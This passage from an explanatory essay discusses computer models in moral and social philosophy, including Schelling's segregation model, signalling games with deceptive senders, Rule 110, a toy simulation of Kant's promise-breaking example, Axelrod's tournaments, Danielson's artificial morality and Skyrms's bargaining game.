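The models also leave out landlords, laws, banks and incomes. Schelling acknowledged that he was setting aside organised discrimination and the economic separation of rich and poor, and thought that individual choice might deserve only third place among the causes of segregation by colour. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online note, praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation began in America. That warning about history is fair, but individual choices may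 still help to keep a city segregated after the discriminatory laws have gone, and this possibility interests Mayo-Wilson and Zollman. Well-integrated cities would be useful evidence too, since any that stay integrated must have some feature the models lack.

### Signals between enemies

The second model is about communication, and its agents, unlike Schelling's, may never settle down. It begins with a game that the philosopher David Lewis invented in 1969 to explain how words could get their meanings without anyone first using words to agree on them.

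One player, the sender, sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other player, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts, each right in a different state. In Lewis's version, both players get 1 point if the act is right and nothing otherwise. The signals mean nothing at first. If the sender says "ka" for one state and "mo" for the other, and the receiver reads them that way, they always succeed, but the reverse code would work equally well.

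To see whether a whole population would arrive at a code, modellers often use the replicator dynamics. For each strategy i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is what that strategy earns on average against the other population as it now stands, and f̄ is the average earnings of the strategy's own population. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. If a fifth of the senders use a code that earns 0.8 when the average sender earns 0.5, the code's share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per unit of time. The equation can describe animals that leave more offspring or people who copy whoever is doing well. Individuals don't need to understand the game.

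The simplest case has only two codes. Let x be the share of senders who use "ka" for true, and y the share of receivers who understand it that way, with everyone else using the reverse code. A receiver who takes "ka" to mean true is right with probability x, and one who takes it to mean false is right with probability 1 − x. Putting these earnings into the equation gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

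and, for senders who want to be understood,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1).

If more than half of each population favours "ka" for true, those shares grow until everyone uses that code. If less than half of each does, everyone ends up with the reverse code. A language appears either way, but with more signals a population can also get stuck with one that only partly works.

Now suppose the senders are hostile aliens who gain a point whenever the humans get it wrong. This changes the sign of one bracket:

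dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y).

If most aliens say "ka" for true, humans learn to understand it that way. The aliens then do better by reversing the code, so they switch. The humans are wrong for a while, and then they switch too. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant throughout, so the two populations move in a closed loop. Averaged over the loop, humans are right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Neither word keeps a meaning, as most people would probably have guessed.

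Elliott Wagner (2011) studied a game with three signals. We can imagine that aliens tell us whether one object is further away than another, closer, or at about the same distance. They want us to think that an object at the same distance is further, that a further one is closer, and that a closer one is at the same distance. These preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wagner showed that the system can become chaotic under the replicator dynamics, although Mayo-Wilson and Zollman had thought that a third signal would make no difference.

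As before, the aliens deceive us for a while, we catch on, and the advantage changes hands again. In a chaotic system, however, nobody can predict far in advance when it will change hands. Nothing in the equation is random, so anyone who knew the exact starting shares could in principle work out the whole future. But a small error in the starting shares grows until it makes the forecast useless. If the error doubled every week, for example, an error of one part in a million would be as large as the thing being predicted after about 20 weeks. Measuring the starting shares a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten weeks.

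The ordinary view that enemies can't communicate is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) varied how far the interests of sender and receiver coincide, and found that this strongly predicts how much information the signals carry. They also found rare cases in which the two sides had almost no common interests but the signals still carried a good deal of information.

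### Coady's Martians

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman present Wagner's game as a test of Coady's claim that Martians who always said false things about absent objects would not seem to be reporting anything.

If the Martians' reports are always false, they are correlated with the facts, although Coady describes them as uncorrelated. Anyone who noticed the pattern could learn quite a lot from them. If there are only two things the Martians could say, the one they don't say is true. If there are three possible distances, a false report rules out one and leaves two.

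The two-signal game gives a different reason to doubt that such a community could last. Once humans learn to reverse what the aliens say, lying no longer benefits the aliens, and they change their code. This supports Coady's suspicion of a language in which everything is false, but the argument is based on what speakers and listeners would learn, whereas Coady's was based on what it means to report something. The three-signal game fits his picture less well. Someone surveying the aliens' statements might find them misleading one month and useful the next, so neither "they report" nor "they don't report" seems to describe the aliens.

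The comparison has a weakness that Mayo-Wilson and Zollman don't discuss. Coady's Martians address each other, while Wagner's senders try to mislead an enemy. To test Coady's case directly, a modeller would need a population whose members take turns speaking and listening, and would have to explain why they gain by deceiving others who will soon deceive them. Wagner's result shows that opposed interests can lead to stranger outcomes than silence, but it doesn't show how Coady's Martians would behave.

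### Rule 110

In Rule 110 there is no learning and nobody has any interests. All the cells in the row change together at each tick of a clock, according to these eight instructions (1 means on and 0 means off):

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Next state of the middle cell** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we read the bottom row as a binary number, we get 110, which gives the rule its name. Starting from one cell that is on, the first six steps are:

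```
0 0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 0 1
0 0 1 1 1 1 1
0 1 1 0 0 0 1
1 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

Anyone can check these rows against the table, but few people could describe the thousandth row. The rule can run any computer program, a property called Turing completeness, and Matthew Cook published a proof of this in 2004. The starting row contains the program and its data, and applying the eight instructions row after row runs the program.

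This matters for prediction because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If we had a method for telling whether a given pattern would ever appear from any starting row of Rule 110, we could write any program into the starting row so that a particular pattern appears if and only if the program stops. We could then use the method to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no such method can exist, even though we know the rule perfectly and it has only eight lines.

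The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a related claim about finite stretches of time. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after many steps with much less work than going through the steps. Cook's and Turing's results exclude a shortcut that works for every starting row of Rule 110 and every question about the long run, but Turing completeness doesn't prove that every starting row is irreducible. If all the cells are off, they stay off, and if all are on, they go off at the next step and stay off.

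Societies are not necessarily as hard to predict as Rule 110. Schelling's line of 70 people settled after two rounds of moves, and he could say beforehand that if they settled, each would end up in a local majority. Even so, Hayes (2013) observed that researchers had explored dozens of variants of the model by computer but proved little about it, and that nobody had been certain it would always settle. Rule 110 shows only that we can't always work out what a process will do by thinking about its rules, even when the rules are simple.

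### Predicting one path and describing many

Simulation has different limits in Rule 110 and in Wagner's game. In Rule 110 every cell is exactly on or off, so a computer that starts from the right row gets every later row right, though the run may take a very long time. If there is no shortcut, that is a reason to simulate, because going through the steps is the only way to find out what a later row will be.

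A simulation of a chaotic system may run quickly and still predict the wrong future, because small errors grow. We never know the exact share of people who follow each strategy. Even if we did, computers round their numbers, usually to about 16 digits, and the rounding error grows too. If it doubled at every step, it would be about as large as the result itself after about 50 steps. The humans therefore can't use a simulation of the three-signal game to predict whether the aliens will be deceiving them on a particular day next year.

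Many runs from slightly different starting points can show how long a spell of successful deception tends to last, how often the humans are ahead, and whether the two sides ever settle on a stable code. Philosophers usually want to know this kind of thing. Coady asked whether a certain kind of language is possible, and the answer doesn't depend on what the Martians say on a particular day.

In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model of opinion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each agent replaces its opinion with the average of all the opinions within a certain distance of its own. When that distance is 0.15, the population typically splits into two camps, and when it is 0.25, the population merges into one. The model isn't chaotic, but the starting opinions are random, so the position on which everyone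 finally agrees changes from run to run. Someone who had watched a single run might report that the group converges on 0.46. Only repeated runs show that the group typically reaches agreement, but not on that particular value.

Even a thousand runs show only how the programmer's model behaves from the starting points tried. If people learn by a process other than the replicator dynamics, the pattern of deception might be quite different, and running the same program again wouldn't reveal the difference.

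### Surprise and evidence

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's wrong guess about the third signal shows that two experts in this kind of model couldn't foresee the consequences of rules they understood well. It isn't evidence that any real group of speakers behaves chaotically, because a model can surprise the people who built it and still not describe any real group. A surprising result can also come from a programming error, so it is a reason to check the code before drawing any conclusion.

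The three models are also a biased sample. A model that did exactly what everyone expected would be hard to publish and soon forgotten. Schelling's model, which has been famous for over fifty years, and Granovetter's model of a crowd both became well known partly because they surprised people. The two-signal game behaves roughly as most people would guess, and this section includes it mainly because the three-signal game does not.

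A surprising model can refute some claims without any data, however. One run of Muldoon and colleagues' program is enough to disprove the claim that a segregated neighbourhood must contain people who want segregation, and the claim that simple rules always have predictable results. Claims about what actually happened do need data. To find out whether the residents of a particular city moved for the reasons Schelling described, researchers have to ask them why they left, or compare the dates they moved with changes in who lived next door.

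## Turning a moral principle into a program

Kant claimed that if everyone broke promises when it was convenient, nobody would believe a promise and promising would disappear. Most readers can picture this at once, but a programmer who wants to simulate it soon gets stuck, because the claim leaves out most of what the program needs.

### What Kant leaves open

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman list questions that a programmer would have to answer and that Kant never asks. Some are about how to represent people. Tom's reputation could be a plain yes or no, a grade such as "fairly reliable", or a number, such as the percentage of promises he has kept. Other questions are about how the society changes over time:

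- **Who learns of a breach?** If Tom breaks a promise to Sally, she may never find out. If she does, she may tell nobody, a few friends or the whole town.
- **How long do people remember it?** A town that forgets within a week gives Tom little reason to worry about his name.
- **How does trust change?** One breach could end Sally's trust in Tom, reduce it slightly, or make her more suspicious of everybody.
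- **What does "convenient" mean?** Tom might break a promise whenever he gains anything by it, or only when he gains more than he expects to lose later. He might also be cautious and consider only the worst that could happen.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that without building a model, nobody can know whether Kant's claim depends on such details. Details of this kind sometimes matter. In *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, Lasquety-Reyes (2023) describes a simulation by Doloswala of how groups react when they discover a liar among them. The agents' forgetfulness affected the groups more than the penalty for lying did.

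### A small model of promising

The following model is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Someone who accepts a promise gains 2 points if the other person keeps it and loses 1 point if not. If people keep a share k of their promises, the average result of accepting one is

2k − (1 − k) = 3k − 1

which is positive only if k is more than 1/3. People therefore accept promises only while others keep more than a third of them.

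Breaking a promise brings a gain, called the temptation, which varies between promises and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Others find out about a breach with probability d, and the person who broke the promise then loses future trust worth 1 point, so the expected loss is d. Suppose that breaking a promise is "convenient" when the temptation is greater than the expected loss. This is true for a share 1 − d of promises. People break those and keep the rest, so the share they keep is k = d.

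| Chance that others find out (d) | Share of promises kept | Average result of accepting a promise | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.4 | People stop accepting promises |
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.5 | People go on accepting promises |

Everyone in both societies breaks promises when it is convenient, but promising collapses in the first society and survives in the second. The societies differ only in how often promise-breakers get caught, a factor Kant doesn't mention.

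The result also depends on the definition of "convenient". If any gain at all counted as convenient, people would break almost every promise, and promising would collapse in both societies. Kant would then be right, but only because the principle would amount to never keeping a promise.

Writing the model down also shows that believing a promise is different from accepting one. At d = 0.5, people break promises as often as they keep them, so nobody has good reason to believe any particular promise. Accepting one is still worthwhile on average, because the recipient gains more from a kept promise than they lose from a broken one. Kant could therefore be right that people would stop believing promises but wrong that they would stop making and accepting them.

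### When trust depends on other people's trust

So far, a good reputation has been worth 1 point whatever other people do. But a reputation for honesty is useless in a society where nobody accepts promises. Let a be the share of people who still accept them, and suppose that future trust is worth a points and not 1. The expected loss from a breach falls to d × a, and so does the share of promises that people keep. Accepting a promise is now worthwhile only if

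d × a > 1/3.

At d = 0.5, this means more than two-thirds of people must already accept promises. Suppose a tenth of the population reconsiders each month, and those people accept promises from then on if others are currently keeping more than a third of them, and refuse if not. If 70 per cent accept promises at the start, people keep 35 per cent of them, so acceptance rises to 73 per cent after a month and about 92 per cent after a year. If only 65 per cent accept at the start, people keep 32.5 per cent, so acceptance falls to 58.5 per cent after a month and about 18 per cent after a year.

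The two societies have the same rules and the same chance of detection, and they began only five percentage points apart. Whether promising would cease therefore depends on where the society starts. A society like ours, in which most people accept promises, might keep the practice even if everyone adopted Kant's principle tomorrow, but the same people might never establish it if they began as strangers who trusted nobody.

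The people in this version look only at what others are doing now. Sophisticated agents would also consider what others are about to do, and then the starting point may not determine the outcome either. Suppose 70 per cent accept promises today but everyone expects acceptance to collapse. A reputation then seems worthless, so people break every promise they are tempted to break, and acceptance does collapse. If the same people expect everyone to go on accepting promises, they keep half of them, and that expectation also comes true.

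### Where algebra is enough and where it isn't

All of this could be worked out without a computer because a single number, a, describes the whole society. One number is enough because everyone knows the true share of kept promises and is equally likely to deal with anyone else.

Some less convenient assumptions can still be worked through with a calculator. Suppose nobody knows the true share of promises kept. Each person hears about five recent promises, picked at random, and accepts promises only if at least two of the five were kept. At d = 0.5, with everyone accepting at the start, people keep half their promises, but about 19 per cent of the population will hear of one kept promise or none, and will refuse. Their refusal makes a reputation less valuable, so people break more promises, and more of the population hears of too few kept promises to accept. In successive rounds, acceptance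 falls from 100 per cent to 81, 67, 55, 42, 28, 15 and 5. If each person heard about 100 promises, fewer than one in a thousand would be misled at the start, and promising would continue almost unchanged. Here, with no change in anyone's honesty, whether the practice lasts depends on how much people hear or remember.

The calculation works only because everyone learns from the same news. If people learn only from promises made to them, someone who has had several bad experiences stops accepting promises and so gets no new evidence. That person may refuse promises for life, even if half of all promises in the town are good. If people also remember who cheated them, a town of 1,000 needs up to 999,000 records, one for each person's opinion of each other person.

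Networks of acquaintance cause similar trouble. Thirty people who deal only with one another and all accept promises can keep the practice going at d = 0.5, even if thousands around them refuse, because a equals 1 within their circle. If some of them begin to trade with outsiders, whether the practice spreads depends on who knows whom. A mathematician may find a formula for a regular network, but when the network is irregular and people have different beliefs and histories, it is usually more practical to run the model many times.

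### A moral question that researchers have programmed

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, wrote a program to study a simpler question of this kind: what would happen if everyone felt at liberty to leave a queue? In it, eight agents on a grid are waiting to collect water and carry it back to their buckets, and no two can occupy the same square. The researchers drew 39 maps with different obstacles and water sources, and on each map one agent leaves the line and heads straight for the water.

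Kwon and colleagues asked what would happen if everyone "felt at liberty" to leave the queue, not what would happen if everyone left. Without this qualification, the principle would make it wrong to become a dentist, because things would go badly if everyone became one. The programmer then has to specify what people do with their liberty. The researchers assumed that agents are selfish and take the shortest path to the water, treating everyone else as a fixed obstacle and planning again at every step. Agents who always chose the shortest path sometimes blocked one another permanently, so the researchers added a little randomness. They also had to decide who moves first, and used the order of the original queue.

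On one map, a narrow path leads to the only well, and the agents enter two at a time. When one agent enters before its turn, the total time everyone spends falls, and the times become more equal. Participants still judged the act wrong. In the simulation, everyone was worse off if all the agents felt free to do the same.

Another group of about 50 people watched the videos and estimated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line. Across the maps, their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the program's results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is some evidence that people can imagine what groups will do reasonably well, at least for eight agents they can see on a screen, but it is limited because the estimates were compared with a program and not with a real queue.

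When people's estimates differed from the program's results, either could have been wrong. People's estimates for the same map depended on what happened to the one agent they saw, which suggests that they relied too much on that example. The program could not represent people's ability to anticipate one another's movements and step aside.

### Whether Kant was making a forecast

Some readers of Kant would say that a model of promising misses his point, because he wasn't predicting anything. In *From Kant’s Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an excerpt from a translation of the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a precept that depends even slightly on experience may be a practical rule but never a moral law. But he adds that applying moral laws takes judgement sharpened by experience.

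Kant's example is also narrower than "break promises when convenient". *Kant's four examples of how to apply the categorical imperative* reproduces a version in which a man needs money, knows that he can never repay it, and considers promising to repay it anyway. He knows when he makes the promise that he won't keep it, rather than deciding later based on how strong the temptation is. If everyone in his position does this and lenders can recognise such people, we don't need a simulation to see that lenders would lose money on every such loan and refuse to lend to them.

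If lenders can't tell such borrowers from honest ones, it matters again how many of them there are. A lender who earns 10 per cent interest, and loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults, makes a profit only if more than ten borrowers in eleven repay, so lending would survive if a few borrowers were desperate liars but not if many were.

Kant says that a principle fails his test if nobody can will it as a universal law without contradiction, but philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction he meant. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) compares three readings, using the example of a liar who makes a false promise to get money. On the logical reading, the liar is trying to conceive of a world where everyone in his position makes a certain kind of promise and that kind of promise doesn't exist. On the practical reading, which she defends, his plan would defeat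 itself because he also wills a world where false promises don't get anyone money. She rejects a third reading, which appeals to the natural purpose of promising, because nothing commits the liar to that purpose.

If the logical reading is right, Kant's test isn't a forecast, and a simulation could seemingly neither confirm nor refute it. But this depends on how defenders of that reading explain why promises wouldn't exist. In what Korsgaard considers perhaps the clearest version, promising has died out because too many people broke their promises, which is a claim about how a society would develop. To avoid such claims, a defender can instead say that nobody can make a promise to a person who won't accept it, and that people who know everyone is lying won't accept. The argument then rests on what promising is and what it means for a law to be universal.

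Social consequences matter more on the practical reading, because whether a false promise would still get the money depends on what lenders would do. Korsgaard notes that practices can survive some violations but not universal ones, and admits that it is hard to say exactly when a practice exists. A model can help with the cases in between. She says that promises secure loans only because people believe them, which people do only if promises are normally true. In the promising model at d = 0.5, half of all promises are false and people still accept them, so someone who breaks promises when it benefits them can often succeed even though everyone else does the same. On this reading the principle seems to pass the test, at least in that imaginary society.

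Few Kantians would conclude that breaking half of one's promises is permissible. They could fairly reply that the model tests a loose paraphrase of the borrower's maxim. They could also say that the universal law test doesn't rule out every wrong act. Korsgaard accepts this for killing out of revenge, since the killer's purpose would succeed even if everyone did it, and thinks Kant's principle of treating people as ends deals with such cases better.

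Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, disagrees with her reading and argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. A philosopher who accepts Stapleford's view can still use a simulation to find out whether promising would disappear, but the answer may have no bearing on whether Kant's argument works.

The choice of reading also affects what the programmer should measure. A programmer who follows Korsgaard should record whether the agents achieve what they set out to do, rather than whether the practice still exists at the end of a run. If everyone helped the poor, there might be no poor people left and giving to them would cease, so a programmer who checked only whether the practice survived would have to condemn charity along with lying. Korsgaard replies to the charity example that people who give want to relieve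 poverty, and a world without poverty fulfils that purpose.

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone acting immorally. A programmer who agreed with Mill would add up everyone's gains and losses. At d = 0.5, accepting a promise brings 0.5 points on average, compared with 2 if everyone were honest, so the principle does badly by this measure even though promising survives. Korsgaard objects that if we define a rational person as one who opposes bad consequences for everyone, we assume the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove.

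A simulation is even less useful for the second part of Kant's test. As *About the Groundwork* explains, Kant thought that a world in which nobody helps anyone else could exist, but that nobody could will to live in it, because that would mean willing that they go without help they might need. A programmer could easily simulate such a world, as Kant would expect, but the simulation would not show whether anyone could will to live in it.

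### What philosophers might learn by writing programs

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman also argue, independently of their comparison with thought experiments, that writing models makes people better at philosophy, especially at finding hidden assumptions and distinguishing similar concepts. A reader of Kant knows roughly what "belief" and "promise" mean and fills in the details without noticing. Programmers have to supply every detail themselves, because a variable's name doesn't affect how the program runs.

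They follow the modeller Joshua Epstein in saying that anyone who imagines how a society would develop is already using a model. In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) answers such people, when they ask whether he can validate his model, with "Can you validate yours?" He adds that someone with an explicit model can try a huge range of parameters to see which matter, and he doesn't see how anyone could do this with a model in their head. For example, in the version of the promising model where trust depends on trust, the share of people who must accept promises at the start to keep promising from collapsing is 1/(3d). This share falls from 83 per cent at d = 0.4 to 37 per cent at d = 0.9, and below d = 1/3 promising collapses from any starting point.

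Epstein's point about imagination is a good answer to people who think they can predict social change without assuming anything, but it is less convincing as a description of programming. A reader who imagines Kant's world probably has no view, even a hidden one, about how many past promises people remember. A programmer who chooses five or 100 is therefore filling a gap rather than uncovering the reader's assumption. This is still useful, because the gap shows that the reader had less reason to be confident than it seemed. But if the resulting model behaves unexpectedly, the reader can fairly say that it was never their model. And if the logical reading of Kant is right, he wasn't imagining a process, so Mayo-Wilson and Zollman are wrong to say that he too was running a model.

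The second thesis is a claim about cause and effect, and Mayo-Wilson and Zollman admit that their evidence for it is personal experience and plausible but untested ideas about how people learn. Building models has clarified their own thinking, and they have seen their students improve. They point out that philosophers have equally weak evidence for the benefits of ordinary philosophical training. This is a reasonable reply to philosophers who demand more proof from modellers than from everyone else, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. Students who choose a modelling course may already differ from other students, and teachers tend to notice the ones who improve. A fairer test would randomly assign students to write a program, an algebraic model or an essay about the same argument, and then ask them to find the hidden assumptions in a new argument.

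The algebraic group would matter because the benefit may come from being explicit rather than from programming. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman acknowledge that anyone who builds a mathematical model of Kant's example should face the same questions. They only suspect that programming makes those questions harder to avoid. The model of promising gives some support to both possibilities. Algebra was enough to show that detection, the starting point, and the difference between belief and acceptance matter. But Kwon and colleagues might not have noticed that they needed a rule for who moves first if they hadn't had to make eight agents move around a grid.

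### Bad habits

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman concede that modelling can also teach bad habits, such as adopting an assumption just to have something to run, even when the results depend heavily on it. They credit the philosopher Jason McKenzie Alexander for their warning about assumptions that a programming language makes easy. In a language built around a grid, for example, a programmer can easily have people make promises only to those on neighbouring squares, whether or not real promises work like that.

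The promising model makes such an assumption. It spreads temptations evenly between 0 and 1 only because this makes the share of kept promises equal to d. In real life, most promises are probably not very tempting to break. Suppose instead that the share of temptations below any level t is √t, so small ones are the most common. If future trust is again worth 1 point, people keep a share √d of their promises. At d = 0.2 that is about 45 per cent, and promising survives instead of collapsing. The result in the first row of the table therefore depended on a choice made to simplify the algebra.

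Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think a model can include false assumptions, but that it is a mistake to be confident in a conclusion that depends on one. The names of variables create a related risk, because programmers and readers who see the word "trust" may forget that in the program it is only a number of points. Nothing in the model of promising represents an obligation, so a philosopher who thinks obligation is essential to promising could say that the program models risky bets instead.

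They reply that people can pick up bad habits from any method. Students who learn to value rigour above all else can produce arguments that are logically valid but useless, and nobody proposes giving up logic for that reason. They expect that modellers can be trained to be modest about what their models show. They may well be right, but they have no measurements of the effects of this training or of the benefits of modelling.

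## What happens when many agents follow a moral principle

In discussing promising, Kant asked whether a principle could still serve its purpose if everyone acted on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked a similar question about whole theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does.

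Two self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma both defect and get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Parfit didn't think this refuted self-interest as a theory of individual rationality, since such a theory need not work for groups. He was more worried about common-sense morality, which gives parents special duties to their own children. If the points go to the players' children, each parent does better for their own child by defecting, but both children end up worse off than if both parents had cooperated. Parents who cared equally about both children would cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other parent cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other parent defects.

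Whether a theory defeats itself can depend on the size of the group. Suppose each person has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a common fund, which triples whatever goes in and divides the result equally among the group. In a group of two, Anna gets back 1.5 points for the point she puts in, so she contributes even if she is selfish, and both people end up with 3. In a group of four, she would get back only 0.75. Selfish people then keep their points and end up with 1 each, although they would each have had 3 if everyone had contributed.

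The effects of following a moral principle also depend on the make-up of the group. In a stag hunt, hunters meet in pairs. Two who both hunt stag get 4 points each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. *Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2021) distinguishes between asking what would happen if I alone changed my behaviour and asking what would happen if everyone did. A hunter who asks only the second question always hunts stag, and so gets nothing among hare hunters. But once more than three-quarters of the population hunts stag, even a selfish hunter does best by hunting stag. A forum post, *Quick summaries of two papers on Kant and game theory*, concludes that a lone deontologist produces bad consequences but a society of them produces good ones.

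Parfit's definition supposes that everyone follows the theory. With a simulation, researchers can also study populations in which only some agents follow it, and let that share change as agents copy whoever is doing well.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod invited experts on game theory to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. His first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered the winner, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged about 504 points a game, compared with the 600 each player would earn if both always cooperated. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and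 tit for tat won again.

Tit for tat wins tournaments even though it can never beat the opponent it is playing, since it defects only after the other player has defected. Against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. Its total is high because it gets 600 points with any partner willing to cooperate, while more aggressive programs provoke each other into long runs of mutual defection.

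A short calculation shows how much this depends on the length of the game. Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and constant defectors, who meet at random and play n rounds. Tit for tat earns more on average if its share of the population is greater than

1 / (2n − 3).

Over 200 rounds, tit for tat earns more than defection once more than 1 in 397 agents play it, so a few reciprocators can take over a large society of defectors. Over three rounds, more than a third of agents must play it, and over one or two rounds it never earns more.

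The result also depends on which programs enter. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When somebody entered it in the second, other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate, and it finished 24th.

Mistakes also disrupt cooperation between tit-for-tat players. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another accident occurs. That accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. When accidents are rare but the game is very long, each player averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had chosen every move by tossing a coin.

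In his encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson makes a more general point about Axelrod's findings. Tit for tat's success shows that it is an equilibrium, meaning that it is rational to play if enough others do. But the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, so a moral philosopher who hoped to discover the best strategy must explain why a society should settle on one rather than another.

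In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) even doubt that repeated play reliably leads to cooperation. They added a class of strategies called ambiguous reciprocity, which earlier modellers had generally ignored, and found that it undermines cooperation among people who meet repeatedly. Axelrod's broader claim still holds as a claim about what is possible: reciprocity can sustain cooperation without a central authority. The evidence for recommending tit for tat in general is much weaker.

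### Agents that can inspect one another's principles

Tit for tat relies on retaliation, so it works only if the players expect to meet again. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that cooperation can be rational even when two people meet only once. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what benefits them most, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If people can tell which kind they are dealing with, constrained maximisers will cooperate with each other and refuse to be exploited, while straightforward maximisers will miss the benefits of cooperation. A self-interested person would then have a reason to become someone who keeps agreements.

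Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, turned this argument into a tournament between programs that can test and copy one another's principles. His moral robots did better than their amoral competitors, as Gauthier would have hoped. But he also built a robot, the reciprocal cooperator, that did better than a simple conditional cooperator. It cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on the robot's, and defects against anyone who would cooperate regardless.

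Here is what each type earns in a single game, using the usual payoffs:

| Points earned by | against an unconditional cooperator | against a constant defector | against a conditional cooperator | against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Constant defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
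| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Gauthier's argument was meant to give selfish people a reason to be moral. When Danielson followed it through, the most successful agent was the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates with agents that cooperate only in return but exploits those that cooperate unconditionally. The conditional cooperator earns the same except when it meets an unconditional cooperator, which it doesn't exploit.

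Reciprocal cooperators have an advantage only when the population includes unconditional cooperators they can exploit. A society of conditional cooperators tolerates unconditional ones, who earn as much as everyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are any, a reciprocal cooperator who arrives will earn more than the existing members.

Whether conditional cooperation pays also depends on how well people can judge one another. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and half are constant defectors, and each conditional cooperator judges the other player's type correctly with probability q. The conditional cooperators earn more than the defectors only if q is above about 68 per cent. If nine-tenths of the population are defectors, q must be above about 86 per cent, because conditional cooperators meet more people they might wrongly trust and fewer they can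 gain from trusting. Gauthier assumed only that people are partly transparent, so whether his argument succeeds in a given society depends on the value of q there, which nobody has measured.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they have perfect access to each other's programs. If two agents each decide what to do by running the other's program, neither ever reaches a decision. A programmer can avoid this by having agents cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but they will then refuse to cooperate with an agent whose program expresses the same principle in different code.

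### Dividing a cake

Brian Skyrms used a different game to study fairness. Two players each write down how much of a cake they want, without consulting each other. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Most people ask for half. Standard game theory doesn't explain why, because demands of two-thirds and one-third are also an equilibrium.

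*Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny 1998) describes Skyrms's simplest version, which has only three kinds of player. Modest players demand a third of the cake, fair players a half and greedy players two-thirds. They meet at random, and each kind becomes more common if it gets more cake than average. Modest players always get their third. Fair players get their half unless they meet a greedy player, and greedy players get cake only when they meet modest ones.

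In *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999), about 62 per cent of populations that start with random proportions of modest, fair and greedy players end up with everyone demanding half the cake. The rest end up half modest and half greedy. Both types then average a third of a cake, so a third of all the cake is wasted, and everyone would be better off in the fair society. But a single fair player who arrives averages only a quarter, because half the people she meets are greedy. No one can do better by changing strategy alone, so the population stays stuck.

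Skyrms found that fairness does much better if players are somewhat more likely to meet their own kind. He represented this with a number e, which raises the chance that a player of type i meets another of the same type from pᵢ, that type's share of the population, to

pᵢ + e(1 − pᵢ).

At e = 0.2, almost every starting population becomes fair. This is because a rare fair player in the population of modest and greedy players now meets another fair player with probability e, and earns 1/4 + e/2 on average. When e is greater than 1/6, that is more than the third of a cake that everybody else gets.

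D'Arms and colleagues rebuilt Skyrms's model to test how far its result could be trusted. Skyrms had solved the replicator equation, which treats the population as infinite. They instead paired individuals at random in a finite population and averaged over many runs. The results were nearly the same, including the effect of correlation, so Skyrms's finding is robust to this change.

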